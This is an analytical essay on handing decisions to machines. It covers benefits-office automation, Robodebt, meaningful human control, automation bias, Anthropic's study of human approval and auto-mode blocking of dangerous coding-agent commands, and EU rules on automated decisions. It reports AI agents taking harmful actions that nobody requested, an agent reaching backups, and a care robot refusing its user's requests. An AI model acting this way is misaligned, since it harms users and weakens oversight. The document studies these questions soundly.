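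### Five questions about replacing a person

In his 2021 talk, Decker divides the context into five questions: can the machine replace the person technically, economically, legally, ethically and socially? He illustrates the technical question with a robot vacuum cleaner and a kitchen robot. For the economic question, he shows a robot that cleans the windows of an exhibition hall in Leipzig with 10,000 square metres of glass. Such a robot would not be worth buying for a house with six windows.

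Decker's legal example is a service robot with a learning algorithm, presumably because its maker can't predict what it will have learned by the time it hurts someone. He illustrates the ethical question with care robots and with Paro, which its developer offers for "psychological enrichment". He adds the social question later in the talk.

The benefits office might answer yes to the first two questions but be stopped by the third. Its program may find mismatched files better and far more cheaply than a caseworker, while the law still requires an official to decide. Even if Parliament changes the law, someone still has to ask whether a woman should lose her rent money without having spoken to anyone, and how people in a town will cope with an office that no longer has a counter.

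Decker does not rank the questions, so a manager who gets four yeses and one no can't tell from the list whether the no is decisive. The list is most useful to someone who would otherwise have asked only the economic question.

### What the German group recommended

The study group that defined technical, personal and ideal autonomy in 2001 recommended above all that people should continue to set the ends, a recommendation Decker quotes in full. The group connects this with a ban on treating people merely as instruments, and it wanted designers to observe that ban when they arrange who decides over whom.

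That ban has become more relevant in practice since 2001. Tomašev and colleagues note that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns tasks to workers and sets their performance measures, and they cite research linking such systems to stress and worse jobs. People at the company still set the goals, but a driver who takes orders from the software all day may feel that somebody is using him as an instrument.

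The group also held that people can take responsibility for a robot only if they can control it, meaning that they can see how it works, predict what it will do and influence it. Paluch, Aal and colleagues (2023), in *Heteromated Decision-Making*, found a similar wish for predictability in workshops on care robots with ten experts from Austria, Germany and Japan. One expert described a carer and a robot leading an exercise class together, and said that the robot's autonomy "might even be a problem" because the carer is supposed to have control. The same expert pointed out that complete safety is impossible, and that anyone who wants robots to work autonomously has to allow them some room.

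The most demanding recommendation is that whenever a robot gets some latitude to decide, the people affected should know about it and consent, expressly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care especially, they should be able to veto it by refusing. This works for a patient who doesn't want a robot to lift her out of bed, because a nurse can do it instead. A pedestrian has no such alternative when a self-driving car comes down her street, and if her presence on the pavement counts as tacit consent, the requirement does very little to protect her.

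A veto would also defeat the purpose of the benefits office's checks, since anyone hiding a job would use it. As a weaker safeguard, the office can tell a claimant that a program picked out her file and let her ask for an official to decide before her payments stop.

### Where surprises are acceptable

Predictability is hard to combine with learning. Decker explores this conflict using AlphaGo, whose developers trained it on 30 million moves from games between people, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. It then played thousands of games against itself and came up with moves that professionals first took for mistakes and recognized as good only after AlphaGo had played them.

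Decker turns this into a test for other kinds of work by asking whether the people involved can tolerate finding out only afterwards if a surprise was a good one. In Go, the worst result of a bad surprise is a lost game.

It seems acceptable to let a robot museum guide choose its own route. Visitors may enjoy an unusual one, especially if they have had a human guide who was tired of the tour. Decker also describes a robot that gave information to customers in a Japanese shopping centre. Children blocked its way, kicked it and bent its arm until it could no longer do its job. The first remedy was to have it run away from unsupervised groups of children and look for people taller than 1.40 metres. Decker points out that a robot that learned to do its job by trial and error might learn to push the children back. Unexpected behaviour can therefore be welcome in one part of a job (choosing the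 route) and unacceptable in another (dealing with whoever is in the way).

Cars do worse on the test. Suppose cars of one model share what they learn, and those in snowy countries learn the best way to drive on snow. A driver in Spain, caught in a rare snowfall, might then be alarmed by how fast her car takes the bends. Decker also doubts that people want a car that handles slightly differently every morning.

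The wearer of a prosthetic hand may not know why it behaved unexpectedly. It would be useful if hands could learn from one another how to hold an open drinks can without spilling it, but a neural network that learns something new can lose an ability it had. If the hand also takes signals from the brain, an odd movement might come from what the hand has learned or from a new pattern in the brain.

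Decker proposes letting such machines learn in the background. At a routine service, someone retrieves what the machine has learned, and experts in its task decide whether to adopt it, because a maintenance technician can't judge this alone. Someone also has to check that the machine's old abilities still work. Makers could use a track to test how a car drives on snow, but they would have to test a prosthesis with its wearer. Decker admits that this sounds absurd to machine learning researchers, because it gives up the quick adaptation that makes learning attractive. He would allow free learning only where people can limit the task and monitor it.

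The remedy is easier to apply in software. The engineer can give her agent a copy of the booking service, let it try anything there, and move changes to the live version only after she has checked them. She faces Decker's problem again when the vendor replaces the model behind her agent, because the new model may fail at something the old one did well.

### A tool for designers and a framework for delegators

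Millar and Kerr argued for deferring to expert machines, but Millar is much more cautious about moral choices that have no objectively right answer. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar (2016) worries that designers will make such choices for users without asking them. The main example is Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm and rents a care robot so that she can leave hospital early. When she keeps asking the robot for drinks, it calculates that she has had too much and refuses to bring more.

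The tool is a form with twelve parts. A design team describes the robot and a particular user, identifies the feature that causes the trouble, and lists the interests of the designers, the user and everyone else concerned. It then considers which human relationship the robot's job most resembles, and what people in that relationship may decide for each other. The form offers four general responses:

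- Tell the user little about the feature and decide its behaviour for her.
- Tell her about it in detail and still decide for her.
- Let her set its behaviour together with experts.
- Let her set or override it alone.

Millar reasons that Mia's robot resembles a carer in her home, who may advise her to drink less but doesn't ration her drinks. On this view, Mia should set the limit, alone or with experts. To protect its maker from liability, the robot could first give her a task about as hard as getting up to fetch the drink, and refuse to serve her if she fails.

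The conclusion depends on what Mia wants. She may be what Frankfurt called an unwilling addict, who craves the drink and wishes she didn't. If so, a limit she set that morning might respect her autonomy better than obeying her at four in the afternoon. Letting her set the limit allows for this possibility, provided she can't cancel it as soon as the craving starts.

The form at least makes designers ask whether the choice is theirs. Millar cites an online poll about a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and kill its passenger. 77% of participants said engineers had no moral authority to decide this, and they were nearly evenly split on whether users or policymakers should. Millar adds that even a large majority for one outcome would not entitle designers to program it. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*,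 compares such machines to people who make medical decisions for patients who can't make their own.

Tomašev and colleagues write for the delegator, who may be a person or another AI agent. Their strictest rule is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should split the task until each piece can be verified with an available method. For example, the result of "Fix the booking service" is hard to verify, but a program can check whether one failing test now passes and all the others still do.

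The rule works less well in the benefits office. Suppose a claimant's entitlement depends on whether she and a friend live together as a couple. A program can check whether both names are on the lease and whether they share a bank account. Someone still has to judge whether these facts show that they live as a couple, and splitting the task further won't remove that judgement.

Their advice on permissions is more widely useful. An agent can have standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. Where mistakes would be serious, it should get access only for a specific task and only until that task ends, sometimes with a person's approval as well. An agent that passes work to another should pass on only the permissions the work requires, and suspicious behaviour should cancel permissions all the way down the chain. Limits like these would presumably have kept the PocketOS agent away from the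 backups.

The framework does less for people outside the contract. For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent succeeded unless the delegator challenges the result within a set period and puts up a bond. In the benefits case, the office is the delegator. The claimant is the person most likely to know about a mistake, but she is not a party to the contract and can't challenge the result. Millar's tool includes her because it covers "moral users", meaning everyone whose moral situation the technology changes, such as the partner of a woman with an implanted defibrillator.

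Both proposals call for more scrutiny when the possible harm is greater, and the Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues would exempt trivial tasks from the procedure. Neither proposal has much of a track record yet, and Millar says that the tool still needs testing with designers.

### The questions in order

Together, these proposals suggest seven questions for anyone thinking of handing over a decision:

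1. What is the decision, which parts of it would the machine take over, and who has the right to make it now?
2. Whom does it affect, including people who never touch the machine?
3. Can anyone undo it, and how quickly?
4. Who sets the ends, including any trade-offs that a vague goal leaves open?
5. Will errors show, and will they show before they do harm?
6. Who can object, and can the person who hears the objection change the result?
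7. When does the machine's authority lapse?

Decker's legal question comes first because nobody can delegate a right they don't have, and if that right is missing, there is no need to ask the other questions. Whether a decision is reversible depends on who is affected, so that has to be established before reversibility can be judged. The office can reinstate a stopped payment in its own accounts at any time, but the claimant may have lost her flat by then.

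The two invented cases differ most on the question about errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call software engineering an exception among the fields where agents work. Programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly, which also helps developers train the models. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A benefits decision is legal work, so an error may surface only if the claimant complains, and a payment that should have stopped may never be noticed.

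*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines delegation as a permission that a person gives an agent for a fixed interval. The permission expires automatically, and the person can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. Someone therefore has to renew the permission for it to continue, whereas an open-ended permission lasts until someone revokes it. However, a permission that expires halfway through a change to a database may leave the database inconsistent.

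The coding agent does fairly well on these questions. The engineer's job gives her the right to change the booking service, and she chose the goal. Customers depend on the service, but they can complain to a company that can put things right. Tests reveal most errors, she can undo most changes, and she can set the agent's access to expire at eight in the morning. The live database is the exception, but she can withhold its password from the agent.

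### What a review is worth

The benefits office has more trouble with reversibility and with errors that don't show. It could have a caseworker review every order before a payment stops. Let $p$ be the share of orders that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, $k$ the cost of one review and $L$ the cost of one uncaught error. On average a review prevents $p\,c\,L$ worth of harm, so it pays for itself if

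$$L > \frac{k}{p\,c}$$

Suppose the machine gets 2% of orders wrong, a reviewer catches a quarter of the errors, and each review costs 4 euros. Reviewing 10,000 orders then costs 40,000 euros and catches 50 of the 200 errors, so the threshold is 800 euros per error caught. If reviewers catch only 5% of the errors, they find ten for the same money, and the threshold rises to 4,000 euros.

The office may also be able to tell which orders are risky. Suppose 8% of orders are wrong in the riskiest fifth of cases, say those of people with irregular work, and 0.5% are wrong in the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%.

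| Which orders reviewers check | Share of errors caught | Total cost | Errors caught | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 25% | €40,000 | 50 | €800 |
| All 10,000 | 5% | €40,000 | 10 | €4,000 |
| The riskiest 2,000 | 25% | €8,000 | 40 | €200 |
| The other 8,000 | 25% | €32,000 | 10 | €3,200 |

If a wrongful stop costs 1,000 euros, reviewing every decision saves more than it costs. But reviewing only the riskiest fifth is better value, because it catches 40 of the 50 errors for a fifth of the money.

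Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly cancel 1% of the 9,800 correct orders, and each mistake costs the public 300 euros, the total cost rises by 29,400 euros. If they review every order and catch a quarter of the errors, this added cost raises the threshold from 800 to 1,388 euros.

The least certain number is probably $c$, because an office can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss by counting the ones they catch. It could estimate $c$ by adding files with known mistakes to the pile and counting how many of them the reviewers catch.

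### What the sum leaves out

Somebody has to choose $L$. A wrongful stop might cost the office 60 euros for a letter and a late transfer, and cost the claimant 3,000 euros if she has to move out of her flat. At 60 euros, no review in the table pays for itself. At 3,000 euros, reviewing every order pays for itself if reviewers catch a quarter of the errors, but not if they catch 5%. The choice of figure nearly settles the matter, so it belongs with the setting of ends. Parliament could set the figure, or at least require the office to publish it, since the office pays the reviewers and so has an interest in a low one.

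The sum also leaves out consent. A bank customer may accept a small risk of a blocked card in return for protection against fraud, and she can change banks if she regrets it, but the claimant has not accepted the risk and can't go to another benefits office. If the office owes the claimant a reason from someone who can reverse the decision, it does so even when the sum doesn't justify reviewing every order beforehand. A good appeal after the decision might meet that duty if it is quick enough to save the flat.

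Finally, the formula gives every error the same weight, whoever suffers it. The 200 wrong orders could hit 200 households once each, or 20 households ten times each. Most families can borrow to cover one missed payment, but hardly any can cover ten. Errors of this sort tend to repeat, because whatever caused the first one (a common name, say, or irregular work) is still there the following month. An office that looks only at its average error rate will not notice that the same households are affected each time.

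### Robodebt

Australia ran a scheme of this kind, which became known as Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains, the department took each person's yearly income from tax data, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

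This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so the comparison makes it look as though she hid 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

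Robodebt fails the first of the seven questions. Raising debts this way contravened the Social Security Act, so the department had no right to do it by hand and therefore no right to pass on to a machine. In a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, remarked on "how little interest there seems to have been" in making sure the scheme was legal. She also wrote that its planners gave little thought to how it would affect welfare recipients, which is the subject of the second question.

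The harm was hard to undo. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and that some took out loans or used up their retirement savings to pay. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or an average of up to $4,300 each. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

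The scheme satisfied the German group's rule about ends, because a minister, not the machine, set the goal of recovering money. It still went badly wrong. The rule doesn't help much when nobody examines the means. The harm from errors was also easy to misjudge, because a false debt that somebody pays can look like a success to a department that is counting on recovered money.

Robodebt's errors did not appear where the department would have had to notice them. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt royal commission findings* quotes Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, as saying the scheme shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. The system treated a mismatch as a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues' idea of assuming success until someone objects has the same weakness when the people who bear the errors are poor, busy or frightened.

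Many people still objected. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging, and that the scheme continued until 2019. A person who won cleared her own debt, but the rule that produced it stayed in force. The question about objections therefore has to cover the rule as well as the single case. Somebody who hears the same complaint fifty times needs the power to stop the program.

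An expiry date for Robodebt might have helped, though probably not by itself. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), yet the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. Politicians had several chances to reconsider it, after the pilot and in later budgets, but used them to expand it. Renewal is a safeguard only if it depends on evidence about errors, such as how many debts tribunals have overturned.

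IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and takes the commission's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". Judging by the formula for reviews, human reviewers would have helped only if they were free to ask for payslips and to reject the averaging itself. Reviewers who used the same averages would have found the arithmetic correct every time, so their catch rate would have been zero and no number of them would have been worth paying for.

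Australia has since run into a similar problem in aged care. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on a digital tool that assesses older people for care. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), human assessors can't change the tool's results even when they judge them clinically inappropriate. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

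## Whether human approval keeps a decision in human hands

Even if Australia let its aged-care assessors change the tool's results, they might rarely do so. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits office may have the right to refuse any stop the program proposes and still sign every one. She then has formal but not real authority over the decision.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued early on that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Governments took up the phrase before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, and treated the machine as part of the process through which people act.

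### Tracking and tracing

A system satisfies *tracking* if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. It must also respond correctly when the facts are different, so a good record isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this very well, but by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

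A system satisfies *tracing* if at least one person who helps design or use it understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing then fails because each group has only one of the two kinds of understanding.

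A caseworker's approval can leave both conditions unmet. Suppose the program matches claimants to payroll records by name alone, and the caseworker sees only a summary reading "undeclared income: likely". The decision should depend on whether the claimant has a job. But the program would propose stopping the claimant's benefits, and show the same summary, even if the job belonged to someone else with the same name, so the caseworker's approval doesn't make the decision respond to the facts. She doesn't know how the matching works. The vendor's engineers do, but they believe that catching mistakes is her job.

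The engineer's coding agent may do better while she is asleep. Suppose she has written tests for everything she cares about in the booking service, withheld the database password, and told the agent to stop if a repair would change what customers pay. If she had cared about different things, she would have written different tests, and the agent would have produced different work. So it responds to her reasons all night, unsupervised, as far as her tests express them. To satisfy tracing as well, she has to know what the tests don't cover and accept responsibility for the result.

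Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accordingly deny that someone must approve each action shortly before it happens. They even count changes to the surroundings as a way of keeping control, such as building separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. But Battaglia cites Amoroso and Tamburrini, who argued in 2020 that whoever controls a weapon must be able to step in as a failsafe when it malfunctions. The sleeping engineer can't step in, which hardly matters for a repair she can undo in the morning but would matter a great deal for a weapon.

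### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but the definition doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit this, and accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander can have meaningful human control over a weapon she knows can't obey the laws of war. If she uses it for an unlawful attack because of the advantage it brings, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, since it responds to her reasons and does what she wants.

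They reply that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be acceptable. People still have to answer a moral question for each setting, which is whose reasons are relevant and which ones. For example, a self-driving car should respond to public authorities' traffic rules, and perhaps to some unwritten conventions, but not to its owner's private interpretation of the speed limit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work out the tracking condition in more detail for cars that a person and a computer take turns driving.

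The reply seems right, but it means that "under human control" is an incomplete description unless we specify which humans. Suppose a minister wants the benefits program to recover as much money as possible, while Parliament wants it to pay everyone who is entitled. A program that stops thousands of doubtful payments tracks the minister's reasons very well. To object, a critic has to argue that Parliament has the right to set the program's goal, which is a claim about decision authority and doesn't follow from the definition of control.

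### How well people review machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, from about 82% to about 46%.

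People can also trust a machine too little. To see the net effect of both mistakes, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker does.

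They expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The combinations did clearly better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% CI $-0.39$ to $-0.07$). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but putting a person in charge of a better AI produced worse results than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

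In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human approval works worst where the machine already outperforms an office's staff, which is also where the office is most tempted to automate.

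Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options ($g = -0.27$), while the estimate for creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive but uncertain ($g = 0.19$). Approving or refusing a stopped payment is a choice between fixed options.

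The results varied enormously between experiments, and most researchers used their own test platforms, so the averages can't predict how a particular office will do. The experiments also predate today's models. If machines have since overtaken people at more tasks, human review now makes the result worse in more cases. But reviews can also serve to prevent disasters, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent one that matters more than all her small mistakes.

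Combining people's answers with a machine's gives better results than having a person approve the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, groups mixing people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so combining their answers partly cancels the mistakes out. A reviewer approving a machine's answer sees it before she has formed her own, and automation bias can then lead her to accept its mistakes. An office could get some of the benefit of combining answers by having a caseworker write down her own view of a file before she sees the program's recommendation.

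### Approving a coding agent

Coding agents are a good test of approval at high volume because their users approve or refuse commands all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the individual actions for which Claude Code asked permission. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so this rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. When Claude Code presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they evidently do object when they have a view about what they are shown.

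To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

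Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved and allowed six that the tester had blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
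|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They might have done better if auto mode had first removed the harmless requests, since people seem to pay less attention as they review more requests.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run longer, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Data from real use show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded these sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect differences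 between the people who chose each mode.

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In its earlier study of customers' own agents, Anthropic had estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one impractical.

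A program that blocks the right commands may track the engineer's reasons better than she does by her sixtieth approval request. To satisfy tracing, she or a colleague would still have to know roughly what the program misses, which was 11% of the dangerous commands in this test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its data, because someone who reviews one such change a week is in a very different position from someone who clicks through hundreds of requests.

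### Oversight rules that protect bad systems

Governments have relied heavily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee official algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the overseeing these policies expect, and that by assuming they can, the policies let an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can also shift the blame to that person.

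Suppose a town learns that its fraud-detection program wrongly flags one claimant in ten. If no one reviewed the flags, the council would probably have to fix the program or drop it. Adding a human reviewer lets the council keep the program and promise that staff will catch the mistakes. If staff catch only 5% of them, claimants are scarcely better off than they would be without the review, and the program is harder to remove.

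Green infers this effect from the wording of policies and from experiments on oversight, not from a count of bad systems that stayed in use because they had a reviewer. Some reviewers do catch mistakes, and removing reviewers wouldn't by itself make agencies more careful. Green's proposed remedy accounts for this by requiring an agency to show beforehand that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and that there is evidence its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. This moves the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency, which at least has the time and money to test the system.

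### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can normally obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

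The word "solely" creates a loophole. An office can avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision, so Green argues that the rule encourages superficial review. Regulators have tried to close the loophole by requiring meaningful review. According to Green, their guidance requires the reviewer to be able to overrule the algorithm, to understand it, and to consider the other relevant information herself.

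The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

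The Court considered whether there was a decision, whether it rested solely on automated processing, and whether it had legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The second condition was met because a computer had produced the score. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score affected the woman significantly. The Court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

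Otherwise, the Court reasoned, she would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. SCHUFA knew but wouldn't count as having decided anything, while the bank had made the decision but generally wouldn't know. This split the two parts of tracing between two companies. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

The ruling makes it harder to present an automated decision as a human one when the person nearly always follows the program. It is less clear whether the ruling applies if the benefits office runs the program and signs the stops itself, because the Court stressed the risk of a gap in legal protection where three parties are involved. A claimant could still argue that a signature the caseworker never withholds adds nothing to the program's decision. Article 22 lets Parliament authorise automated stops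 by law if it provides safeguards, including a person to whom the claimant can object.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In March, the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposed amendment would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states did not include this change. The member states agreed on a common position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

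### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. It concerns whether people are able to oversee a system, rather than whether a machine decided alone, as in Article 22. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

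This describes a review better than the word "solely" does, but it mostly concerns what an overseer is able to do. The testers in Anthropic's study could read and refuse each command, yet most of them approved the dangerous one. A provider could plausibly meet the requirement about automation bias with a training course, but there is little reason to think that knowing about the bias is enough to overcome it.

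None of this binds anyone yet, because an amendment of the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The member states gave the amendment final approval in June 2026 (*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, EUbusiness, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

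### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs time. Hindi reports in *Green* (2025) that, according to Green, overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. A caseworker who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to ring an employer. An office can give her more time by sending her fewer files.

The person approving a decision needs information that doesn't come from the machine. She can't tell from a label and a confidence score that the "wolf" is a husky in the snow, so she needs to see the photograph. To review a stopped payment, she needs the payroll record and the claimant's own account.

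*Competence* means being better than the machine at something that matters in the cases she sees, though not necessarily better overall. If the program finds mismatched records faster but she can tell when two people share a name, she should check the names. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI each handled predetermined parts of a task. The average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on, so an office would have to test its own division of work.

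Her official *power to refuse* also has to be practical to use. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a two-page memo and a talk with her manager, she will approve many stops she doubts. The office can make approving and refusing equally easy, or require a written reason for both.

Finally, the office needs a *record of refusals* and of what happened to each case afterwards. The office can use it to check whether the caseworker's refusals were right, and a run of refusals for the same reason shows that the program needs fixing. Her refusal rate alone doesn't show how many errors she misses, so the office still has to plant some errors. A target for refusals would not help, since a caseworker could meet it by refusing at random.

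## Who is responsible when people and machines act together

Even a caseworker who has enough time and can refuse in practice will approve some wrongful stops. If a woman loses her flat because of one, people will ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of four things.

Someone who asks who is responsible for a loss may want to know what caused it. If a program, a clerk who merged two people's files and a caseworker who signed the decision all contributed, then all three are *causally responsible*, much as a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. The person asking may want a justification from whoever is *answerable*. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), contrasts an answerable person with an eyewitness, who can report how an accident happened but has no conduct of her own to justify. The person asking may also want to *blame* someone, which makes sense only if that someone did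 wrong and has no good excuse. Or they may want compensation, which is a matter of *legal liability*, a legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty.

One person can be responsible in some of these ways and not in others. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver caused the death, but nobody should blame him. It would still be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, because he owes them an account of what he did and how careful he was. His insurer may have to pay even though it played no part in the accident.

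### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He thought we know whom to hold responsible when ordinary products cause harm. If a woman burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. The user knows from written or implied instructions what the product will do, and that knowledge gives her control over it.

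Matthias thought that learning upsets this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the shortest possible, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon, because the lift has been changing its own settings since it was installed. The long wait isn't a sign of bad workmanship either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

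The full argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and enough knowledge of what it will do.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack that control and knowledge.
3. The machines can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias argued for the first two premises and largely took the third for granted. Sparrow (2007) argued for it at length in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

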